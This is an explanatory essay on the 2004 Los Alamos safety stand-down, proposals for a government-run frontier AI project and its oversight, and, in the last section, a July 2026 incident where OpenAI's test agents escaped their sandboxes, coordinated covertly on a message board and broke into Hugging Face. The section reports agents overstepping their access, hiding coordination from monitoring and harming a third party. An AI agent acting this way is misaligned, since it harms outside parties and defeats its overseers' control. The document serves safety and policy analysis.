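On July 7, 2004, staff at Los Alamos reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Nanos, who had once run the Navy's submarine missile program, suspended all but critical work on July 16. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), laboratory officials said employees in both cases had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened.

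Nanos told the whole staff, "I don't care how many people I have to fire", according to *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (Holian, 2004), a *Physics Today* article by one of his physicists. The laboratory and its federal overseers then divided its work into 384 activities and rated 341 as low risk, 25 as moderate and 18, including work with nuclear materials, as high. All the low-risk activities could resume by August 18 and the moderate ones by mid-December. The stand-down officially ended on May 27, 2005, after 315 days, although the Los Angeles Times' *UC May Have to Chip In for Lab Closure* treated the laboratory as fully open from late January.

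The disks reported missing had never existed. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that someone had signed an inventory sheet listing them without taking an inventory, and that the laboratory fired two employees over it. No secrets were lost, but the inventory was a serious failure because its only purpose was to show whether anything was missing.

Reviewers identified 430 safety and security problems that staff had to fix before restarting and another 3,047 that could wait. But the restrictions during the stand-down did not closely match the hazards. Some explosive tests for weapons programs continued throughout under special federal oversight, while many people could not do ordinary office work for the first few weeks.

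It also left less margin in other work. One warhead program had to plan to make twelve months' worth of plutonium parts in ten months, and scientists in another had less time to analyze test data before making design decisions. The laboratory canceled a training session for international nuclear inspectors, and some of the inspectors went into the field without it.

### Counting the cost

Los Alamos estimated the cost at $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, put the upper limit at $370 million. GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate, because nobody had recorded how employees spent their time for the first five months.

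GAO explains the difference with an imaginary unit whose labor costs $10,000 a day. The unit spends 40 percent of its time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work. Once the low-risk and moderate-risk work had resumed, Los Alamos would count $1,000 a day as the cost of the stand-down. The government would still count $10,000, because it treated the whole unit as stopped until its last activity restarted. Its estimate also included $154 million in support costs, such as administration.

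The University of California ran the laboratory under contract. The government proposed to deny it reimbursement for only $14.3 million of the cost of the stoppage, leaving taxpayers to pay the rest. The university therefore bore little of the cost, even though its own staff's conduct had caused the stoppage. This at least gave the laboratory's director no strong financial reason to keep unsafe work going.

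### Was the laboratory unusually dangerous?

Holian argued that the statistics did not support talk of a "cowboy culture". He compared the number of injuries and illnesses needing medical attention per 100 person-years, which covers contractors and construction workers as well as scientists. In a reply to letters about his article, Holian (2005), in *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab’s Safety, Morale, and Leadership*, gave these rates for 2003:

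| Laboratory | Cases per 100 person-years |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 1.9 |
| Oak Ridge | 2.3 |
| Sandia | 3.2 |
| Lawrence Livermore | 3.3 |

The rate at Los Alamos had fallen from 5.6 in 1997 to 1.9 in 2000 and stayed close to that since. By this measure Los Alamos was safer than Oak Ridge, where Row thought the Tiger Teams had changed the culture.

Managers cited a rise in reportable safety, security and environmental incidents at Los Alamos, from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004. But random counts of this size vary by about nine or ten from year to year, so a rise of 17 could easily be chance.

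The managers had better evidence in the kinds of accidents that occurred. In September 2003 subcontractors opening an electrical cabinet were nearly killed or seriously injured, and the following March a crane hit an overhead power line and nearly killed several workers. Injury rates mostly count minor cases, so they can be a poor measure of the risk of a disaster. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and an outside panel later found that BP had mistaken its low injury rate for evidence that its dangerous processes were under control. Holian said that Los Alamos was no worse than its peers for serious accidents, but he gave no separate figures for them.

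He had a stronger argument about the stand-down itself. The rate was 2.0 for the first half of 2004 and 2.5 for the first nine months, so it must have been about 3.5 between July and September. For 7,000 workers, that is about 61 cases in three months instead of 35, which is probably too large an increase to be due to chance. Holian blamed stress and the rush to meet restart deadlines. People may also have started reporting small injuries they would once have ignored, although workers are not usually more willing to report injuries when a director threatens mass dismissals. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

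### Can anyone install a safety culture?

Nanos and Watkins both thought the underlying problem was culture. Federal workplace safety inspectors at OSHA described Watkins's measures as "designed to instill a new culture of safety and health accountability". Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, Kroll and colleagues object that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, it grows out of an organization's history and its distribution of power. For example, a junior operator may feel free to overrule a senior one, but the decision will hold only if the organization has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money to avoid a disaster.

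Events at Los Alamos give them some support. In March 2005, while the stand-down was still in force, several employees breathed radioactive particles after taking off their safety equipment in a contaminated area. That June, two workers inhaled fumes while mixing acids, and one of them did not tell management for seven weeks, even though he had been in the hospital. In 2006, a contract employee unlawfully took classified information from the laboratory, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

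Calling the problem cultural also implicated every employee. Keinigs, a physicist with 21 years in his division, denied that a few incidents among more than 7,000 employees revealed a laboratory-wide culture, and said that morale was very low. *A Nuclear Lab's 'Cowboy Culture'* (Los Angeles Times, 2004) described bumper stickers in the town that read "Striving for a Work-free Safe Zone". Holian feared that the laboratory would lose its young scientists and struggle to hire good new ones. Rickover could choose his recruits and teach them his methods from the start, while Nanos inherited established scientists who could resign. A government that took over an existing AI company would also inherit established staff who could resign.

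Managers can still change the conditions in which people work, and habits may follow. At Oak Ridge, calibration technicians came because a senior manager insisted, whatever the researchers thought of the rule. Kroll and colleagues also accept that some kinds of team training can improve safety substantially by helping people speak up across ranks and share an understanding of what a system is doing. In *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership*, Herbert (2005), another Los Alamos employee, described a good culture as the product of "a million correct decisions made every day". Managers can make many of those decisions easier.

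The disks are the clearest example. Los Alamos had more than 80,000 classified disks and drives in late 2003. By the spring of 2005 it had moved much of the information to secure networks, destroyed most of the disks and drives, and put the remaining 20,000 in 20 central libraries, where security specialists checked them every day. Thousands of scientists no longer had to remember to lock up a disk, and the change did not depend on anyone's attitude. It probably did more for security than the speech about firing people, but it could not stop someone determined to take information out, as the 2006 case showed.

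### Operations and experiments

The two episodes suggest that naval discipline suits operations but not research. Procedures are useful when people repeat a hazardous task many times and know what should happen. But an experiment may show that the procedure itself is wrong.

The accidents at Los Alamos fit this distinction less neatly than Nanos's critics might expect. GAO lists eleven safety incidents before the stand-down, including a fall from a ladder, an exposure to plutonium during a routine inventory, the electrical cabinet and the crane. Judging by the short descriptions, only one, in which the contents of a chemist's dish burst into flame, seems to have come from an unexpected experimental result. The student with the laser was also doing an experiment, but the need for goggles was already known. Most of the danger in a research laboratory seems to come from routine work, which procedures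 can cover.

Some experiments are themselves hazardous, though. In May 1946 Louis Slotin, a physicist at Los Alamos, was showing colleagues how close he could bring a plutonium core to a chain reaction. He lowered a metal half-shell over it and held the gap open with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Another physicist, Harry Daghlian, had died after an accident with the same core the previous August. Slotin had done this demonstration many times, so by then it was really a routine operation rather than an experiment, but he did it without the spacers meant to keep the shell from closing.

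Los Alamos then stopped assembling cores by hand and built machines that scientists controlled from about a quarter of a mile away. The Critical Experiments Facility grew out of this work. In July 2004, a week before Nanos stopped the whole laboratory, the facility halted many of its operations because of a violation of its safety requirements.

Physicists also had a procedure for safely finding a critical mass they did not know in advance. As they add fuel to an assembly that contains a neutron source and is not yet critical, the fuel multiplies the source's neutrons by a growing factor, *M*. As the assembly nears a self-sustaining reaction, *M* grows without limit, so 1/*M* falls toward zero. Suppose that 1/*M* is 0.5 with 10 kilograms of fuel and 0.4 with 12 kilograms. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 20 kilograms, the estimated critical mass. A common rule is to add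 no more than half of the remaining amount, here 4 kilograms, and then measure again and redraw the line.

The method works because 1/*M* gives warning. Los Alamos had no such warning before the Castle Bravo test in March 1954. Its scientists expected the hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute little. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died later that year. The test team had followed its procedures, which relied on the predicted yield.

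The 1986 Chernobyl accident began with a safety test that had a written plan. Kroll and colleagues describe how officials delayed the test for many hours so the reactor could keep supplying electricity to factories with quotas to meet. The late shift then ran the test without recognizing that the reactor was in a dangerous state. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat, but the operators carried on at about 200. A plan for a hazardous experiment has to state the conditions under which it applies, and staff have to stop when those conditions no longer hold.

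### Where the line would run in an AI project

Much of the dangerous work in a state-run AI project would be routine, such as issuing and cancelling agents' passwords, copying model files and opening network connections. Staff would do these tasks every day and know the right result in advance, so written steps and a check by a second person would suit the tasks well.

Other tasks combine routine work with research. When evaluators test whether a new model can break into a computer network, for example, nobody can write down the answer beforehand, but an operator can check before every test whether the network connects to the internet. Researchers could design the test freely within limits that somebody else had set and checked, including which machines the model could reach, how long the test would run and what would end it. Unlike the night shift at Chernobyl, they would stop and ask if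 they needed to change a limit halfway through.

Training runs are harder to classify. A run that repeats an old recipe at ten times the scale may look like an operation to the engineers who launch it, but the resulting model could have abilities that no earlier model had. Bravo is the better comparison. A project should therefore sort its work by what a system could reach or damage if the predictions about it were wrong, and give little weight to an engineer's confidence that a run is ordinary.

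Los Alamos sorted 43 of the 384 activities, or about 11 percent, into the moderate-risk and high-risk groups. If the same share applied to an AI project that launched 400 runs a month, about 45 would need a close review. If three reviewers spent a day on each, the work would occupy between six and seven people full time, compared with about 57 to review every run. There is no reason to expect the same proportions in AI work, and researchers in a hurry would be tempted to label their experiments as routine, so someone outside the research team would have to check the labels.

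Sorting work by risk in advance would also allow a smaller stoppage. The government's site manager at Los Alamos had discussed limited stand-downs at individual facilities before July 2004, but he and the laboratory's managers never agreed on a plan. They worked out the risk levels only after everything had stopped. An AI project with a current list of its activities ranked by risk could halt the riskiest 5 percent within an hour and let the rest continue.

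Researchers could also borrow the physicists' gradual approach by pausing a large training run at intervals to test the model before continuing. But AI has no established equivalent of 1/*M*, a quantity that reliably approaches a known value as danger nears. Test scores might rise steadily without revealing an ability that nobody thought to test for. A cautious project would keep a new model on a closed network until testing was finished, and would limit its access as if it were more capable than its researchers expected.

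## Designs for a government-run AI project and the breadth of its mission

The Los Alamos scientists who argued with their director about safety still agreed on what the laboratory was for. A state-run frontier AI project would start without such agreement. People have been drawing up plans for one since about 2019, but they have argued mostly about who should be in charge and said much less about what the project should make and for whom.

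### Six designs

The earliest plan is also the closest to the Naval Reactors model. Two naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, proposed it soon after the Pentagon created its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, in the same War on the Rocks article that proposed reactor-style training for sailors. They wanted the Chief of Naval Operations to make one officer, with a technical background in AI and operational experience, personally accountable for getting an AI combat system into the fleet. Navy engineers and companies would build it. A signed memorandum with the Joint Center would give the officer a second source of authority, as Rickover had from the Atomic Energy Commission.

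This plan has a mission nearly as narrow as Rickover's, but its second source of authority would not have lasted long, because the Pentagon folded the Joint Center into another office in 2022. The two officers also did not say who could stop the work. They warned that shutting down an AI system during a battle might not be the safest choice.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a much larger project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 manifesto *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to have an AI project under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, and work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would approve trillions of dollars. National security would come first, and companies would develop civilian uses later,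 as Boeing did when it followed its bombers with the 707 airliner.

Aschenbrenner did not say who would head the project, but he suggested that the Senate confirm its key officials. He expected the government to face decisions such as whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests were ambiguous, while spies reported that China was catching up. He was not confident that a government would handle these decisions well, though he trusted startups less.

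Critics answer that most technologies with military uses, including electricity and jet engines, stayed largely in private hands. Governments kept secret only the last steps of turning them into weapons. If AI is more like electricity than a bomb, a government could guard its own applications and leave the industry alone.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and wanted suppliers to fill the program's orders first. It did not say who would lead the program or who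 could stop its work.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how a government-run superintelligence project could work. Harris and Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that the Department of Energy was the most likely owner because it understands supercomputers, energy and secure sites. But most of the energy, defense and security specialists they asked, including some inside government, doubted that officials could run the project day to day. AI companies would therefore do the work under the department's general oversight, with close supervision only of security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. At Naval Reactors, by contrast, headquarters makes the major technical decisions.

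Harris and Harris suggest that private investors pay for the AI and share the profits from any models the project can safely sell, while the government pays for security and oversight. They propose this because of the amount of money involved. The biggest data-center companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal spending that Congress votes on each year. The Energy Department's latest budget request for Naval Reactors is less than 1 percent of that $300 billion. Under this arrangement, the project would serve commercial customers from the start. Its contractors would also have a reason to hurry, which Naval Reactors avoids by paying fixed fees.

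Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has already centralized the work and asks how to make it safer. A board of civilian technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, would decide whether the project could train a model at a new scale or use it internally. The technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. It would do this before training, after the main stage of training, before internal use, and before the model gained access to more systems or computing power. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time.

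Any worker who saw an imminent danger could halt a training run through a single duty officer. That officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. The President could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the workers' power, but thinks requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit the damage. She also accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause at some point.

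Under the last design, which some researchers call soft nationalization, the government would add controls one at a time as its security worries grew, without creating a single project. It might station inspectors in AI companies, take seats on their boards, or require approval for large training runs. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks this has already begun, and counts subsidies, export controls, equity stakes and dependence on government contracts as part of it.

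| Design | Who heads it | Who does the work | Main customer | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy AI office | One naval officer | Navy engineers and companies | The fleet | Not stated |
| "The Project" | Government officials, some confirmed by the Senate | Merged AI companies | The military, then civilians | The government's chain of command |
| The commission's program | Not stated | Companies on long contracts | National security | Not stated |
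| Energy Department project | The department, as supervisor | AI companies | National security, with some sales | Not settled |
| Centralized project with a board | Project leaders and the board | One national project, largely with former company staff | National security | Any worker at first, then the board, or the President |
| Soft nationalization | Nobody | AI companies | Their present customers, with growing state use | The agency that controls the relevant permit |

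Only the Navy plan has a single accountable head, and none of the plans includes an eight-year term like the one the executive order gives the director of Naval Reactors. The Navy plan is also the only one built around a particular product.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the US government has to its own AI project. President Donald Trump created it in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363 and gave it to the Department of Energy, the owner that Harris and Harris had recommended seven months earlier. On its web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the department promises the "world's most powerful scientific platform". According to Jamison's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the program draws on 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists, and its partners include Anthropic, Nvidia and Oracle.

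The director, Darío Gil, used to run IBM's research division and is now the department's under secretary for science. He knows the technology, as the Naval Reactors order requires of that program's director, but he is a political appointee without a fixed term.

Genesis mostly gives researchers access to AI that companies have trained. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a July 2026 demonstration in which users could choose a frontier model through a shared gateway and start work without going through government purchasing. The largest project announced then is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. By October the department had selected 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). *Energy debuts new Genesis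 Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) puts the October awards for second-phase projects at $159 million.

Gil has resisted describing Genesis as an AI project. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he complained that people overlook that it is "AI for something", meaning science and engineering. The National Nuclear Security Administration has a classified AI program under Genesis, but nothing public suggests that it trains frontier models.

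Funding for the Genesis Mission is uncertain. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Both houses of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in three offices. The companies have committed more than five times that amount, but their figure is a running total and the Senate's covers one year. In Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to the program.

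A government that depends on companies for computing and models is in a poor position to give them orders. Rickover's office had its own laboratories and could tell Westinghouse to make zirconium, whereas Genesis receives access to finished models.

No other government is publicly known to train frontier models itself. Kalash describes public computing for domestic companies in India, "AI factories" in Europe, and investment by Gulf sovereign wealth funds. State-backed institutions have built smaller models. A research institute owned by the Abu Dhabi government released Falcon 180B in 2023, and Swiss public universities released Apertus in 2025, but neither matched the best commercial models of its time. A secret project is possible but would be hard to hide. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that rivals would notice the energy use of a computing cluster big enough for the American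 project they describe.

### The argument over ownership

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of the big AI companies. Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, reports that Sanders planned a bill to put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, so that the public would share in the profits and have a say in the technology. According to Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the government would use its voting shares and board seats to influence the companies.

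Trump, too, said he was interested in public stakes. Officials had already discussed the idea with AI companies, and the government had taken a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel the year before. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization.

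Some writers would go further than Sanders. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict that their products will destroy many people's livelihoods can hardly call public ownership unfair. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), would have the government take over the companies if investors turn away. They believe public models could serve democratic values instead of corporate profits.

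In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) bases his case on the danger of AI, which he calls a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. He objects to a bill Anthropic drafted that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He adds that people outside the companies can't tell whether warnings of human extinction are sincere or meant to impress investors.

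That last point is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect the companies, but a weaker one for nationalizing them, because a government owner would also have reasons to hide its failures and could classify them.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues against every form of state ownership. He sees competition as a way to discover which ideas work, and argues that if the government owned part of the companies, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He would address the risks through general regulation and broad-based taxes.

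The naval program offers some support for Thierer's fear that officials would settle on one approach too early. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that reactors cooled by ordinary water came to dominate civilian power largely because the Navy had developed them first, and that other designs might have turned out better. Thierer's argument is weaker for work that has no legitimate private market, such as training a model to attack power grids to learn how to defend them.

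Neither side says much about who would make the technical decisions. Naval Reactors never needed to own Westinghouse or General Electric, because its engineers could specify the work, check it and reject it. Owning half the shares in an AI company would give the government votes on the board, but it would not provide engineers who could judge a training run.

The government might not need shares. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defense, might let a president direct scarce computing power to one project. That would shut everyone else out of frontier training, but whether the government has this power is disputed.

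Ownership also creates an interest in profits. Dolan calculates that the government's $10 billion stake in Intel was worth about $50 billion within a year. If the government held a similar stake in an AI company, an official who delayed a risky product would reduce the value of that stake. Kalash warns about a state that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once. He would put the shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights and keep its managers away from regulatory decisions. This would protect the regulators, but the government would give up most of the control that Sanders wants the shares for.

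### A machine without a specification

The Navy could write down what it wanted from a submarine reactor, and engineers could test whether they had built it. The program's 273 reactor plants came from 33 designs, about eight plants per design, so what operators learned on the first plant of each design could help with the next seven.

A general-purpose model has no such specification. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the model's abilities can surprise even its developers and may arrive in sudden jumps. The project could require that a model never reach the internet during testing, but it could not list everything the finished model must be able to do, so it would not know when the job was done.

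Customers would want different things from the same model. If the model became very good at finding security holes in software, an intelligence agency might want to keep a hole secret and use it for spying, while the Navy and the power companies would want it repaired. Scientists would want to share the model with hundreds of institutions, and investors would want to sell it.

The US government already has a procedure for disputes over security holes in software. Under a 2017 charter, representatives of about ten agencies weigh whether to tell the software's maker about a hole or keep it secret. They consider holes individually, which would be impossible if a model found thousands a week. The agencies would then need a general rule, and engineers might have to train the model to follow it, in which case disagreements between departments would have to be settled in the model's design.

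Refusals raise the same problem, because researchers studying a dangerous virus need answers that a public model should not give. The project could make a different version for each customer, but every version would start from what the original model had learned.

Under the Naval Reactors model, the director settles technical disputes. In an AI project, many of those disputes would also be about policy, so the director would have to choose between other departments' wishes. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board she proposes to technical safety and leave strategy to others. She admits that the line between safety and strategy is blurred, since worry about a rival might lead the board to accept more risk unintentionally.

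A broad mission also makes it harder to show that a system is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that reactor designers must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years of operation. By the arithmetic used earlier for the Navy's record, proving this from experience alone would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, roughly four times what the Navy has accumulated. Designers instead study how each part can fail in a machine with a known job. An AI project might make a convincing safety case for a model that sorts materials data on a closed network, but it could hardly do so for one that would perform any task for any department.

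### A narrower mandate

The Naval Reactors model would fit an AI project somewhat better if the government gave the office a narrower mission. The simplest way is to have the office take over only training runs above a certain size. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI used a size threshold for reporting, requiring companies to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10^26 calculations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

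Anyone could check a numerical limit on computing, but the limit would go out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that first took 10^26 calculations would take about 10^25 after two years, well under the limit. The office would have to keep lowering the limit and would gradually become the regulator of a whole industry.

Harris and Harris suggest instead limiting the project to the "narrowest possible tools" that give the United States a lasting advantage, until researchers are confident that they can control a broad system. One such tool might find and repair faults in the software that runs power stations. It would have a clear customer and something like a specification. For example, engineers could hide, say, 200 faults in a copy of the software and reject any tool that found fewer than 190. But engineers often make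 specialist tools by giving a general model extra training, and these tools keep many of the general model's other abilities.

Alternatively, the office could take on only the training runs and tests that deliberately teach or draw out dangerous abilities, such as breaking into networks or designing viruses. This design comes closest to Naval Reactors because the runs would be few and government would be the main legitimate customer. Most of the requirements would also concern containment, which engineers can specify in advance and operators can study for an examination.

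Its weakness is that it covers only dangers that somebody expected. A company might train a general model for office work and find that it was also very good at breaking into networks. The office would therefore need a rule for taking over such models, and companies would have to test often enough to notice them. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests each time effective computing power, which also counts improvements in method, doubled. Anthropic tested after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after each sixfold one. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would require six, three and two rounds of testing respectively, and a dangerous ability could appear between any two rounds. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams in a government project report an ability to the project's leaders well before it becomes unacceptable. A similar rule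 for companies would leave some room for error.

Naval Reactors has a narrow mission. Its director is responsible for the reactor, but the Navy's commanders decide where the submarine goes and whether it fires. An AI office could likewise train, test and guard models while other officials decided how to use them. This division would be less secure than the Navy's, because anyone who can run a model can also use it.

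### Who would control the office

Rickover's independence made him very hard to remove. Navy selection boards passed him over for promotion twice, which would have forced him to retire in 1953, but senators pressed the Navy until it promoted him. He left only in 1982, in his eighties, when the Reagan administration refused to extend his service. The reactors he controlled could drive ships and make electricity, but an official with the same independence and control of the most capable AI could use it to spy on opponents, break into their computers or deceive his supervisors.

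Aschenbrenner thinks private companies are a greater danger than the state. He writes that a company's head might become able to overthrow the government, and that nobody would let a businessman command nuclear weapons. He trusts the state more because courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long checked its power.

Harris and Harris also favor government oversight, but they doubt that these checks would be enough. They warn that a political appointee serving four years might hold more power than any leader in history. Tight security makes the problem worse, because very few people can see what the project is doing.

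The disagreement depends largely on whether the project would still need many people's cooperation. An officer's refusal to carry out an illegal order is a check only if the officer is needed to carry it out. Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that AI will have replaced most company employees by then, so a chief executive could seize power without their help. The same would be true of the head of a government project, so Aschenbrenner's argument for trusting the state is weakest at the stage he worries about most.

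The proposals contain several safeguards:

- Aschenbrenner wants Congress to know about the project and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. During the Manhattan Project, even the Vice President did not know about the bomb.
- Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, an independent investigator for this one program, with enough technical knowledge to test its safety work.
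- Harris and Harris would let the overseers talk directly to researchers, so that managers could not filter what they heard. They would also forbid anyone to use a highly persuasive AI alone.

Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her paper, but the board she proposes would help limit it. She suggests appointing its members like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the Energy Department on the safety of its weapons sites. That board has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of whom may belong to one party. If a full AI board needed four of its five votes for its most serious decisions, such as approving a new model, no party could make those decisions alone. But the rule would protect less if seats stayed empty, and members might be easy to remove. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member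 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, years before his term ended.

Harris and Harris base their proposals for controlling how people use the AI on nuclear weapons controls. They suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions independently, and finding a way to check the instructions people give the project's most powerful systems. They say that commanders below the President can sometimes launch nuclear weapons, subject to other checks, so an AI project could also delegate some urgent decisions within narrow limits. They acknowledge that every check takes time.

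Rickover's principle that one person must be responsible seems to conflict with this. The two could fit together if one director were responsible for training the models safely and guarding them, while several officials from different departments had to agree before anyone used them for a major operation. The director could refuse an operation on safety grounds but could not start one alone.

The United States once separated custody of its atomic bombs from their use. A 1946 law created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it custody of the weapons, and in July 1948 President Harry Truman refused the military's request to take them over. In 1951, however, presidents began transferring weapons to the armed forces so that crews could use them at short notice, and by the late 1960s the military held nearly all of them. An AI project that separated guarding a model from using it would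 probably face similar pressure whenever a rival seemed to be catching up.

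## Unforeseen failures: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Separating custody of a model from its use only works if the model stays where its custodians put it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

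### What OpenAI was testing

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working break-in. OpenAI runs tests like this to learn how dangerous a model could be, so it switches off the filters that would block such work for an ordinary customer. Each agent had its own task and sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet or to other agents.

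Starting July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95 percent of the agents METR linked to the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

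The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They first got into its systems early on July 11. Less than 13 hours after they became able to run commands on one machine there, they had gained control of several groups of machines. They also copied four private code repositories.

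A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, so activity fell sharply before Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. METR could not find out why they stopped. It suspects that some outside process ended them, but neither report describes anyone at OpenAI deciding to stop the attack.

### Warnings and responses

OpenAI had seen parts of the problem for weeks. The dates and company responses in the table below come from its report.

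| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run left a message asking other agents for a missing file | No response reported |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this at about that time |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents exploring the internal network | On-call staff traced the alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
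| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded a shared internal service, and responders found that it had been compromised | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response reported |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No response reported |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
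| July 19 | Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off an alert | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | OpenAI compared notes with Hugging Face | Concluded that its own agents were probably responsible |

The July 19 alert came eight days after the breach began and concerned a different set of agents, so OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The connection came out almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found some login details among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so during its own investigation.

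OpenAI blocked the test on July 20 and reported the research model's whole family shut down by July 23. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model. On July 29 it found and shut down another version from the same family. Los Alamos had a similar problem when its inventory of classified disks did not match the disks it had. A project cannot be sure it has turned a model off unless it can list every copy it is running.

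OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others, but the account of those warnings is OpenAI's own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives the official period as starting on June 26, but nearly everything it read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from METR's text, although METR says that it marked any removal important to its conclusions. OpenAI's account of May and June is embarrassing to the company, which is some reason to believe it.

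### What was ordinary and what was new

Several of the causes are familiar from earlier accidents. All the sandboxes depended on one shared service, so a weakness in it broke every agent's isolation. OpenAI's monitoring of what models write as they reason had focused on the coding agents its staff used and covered research tests less. Many tasks were broken. In early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know how significant the message board was, though another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI has since promised to specify which teams must respond and who may pause the work.

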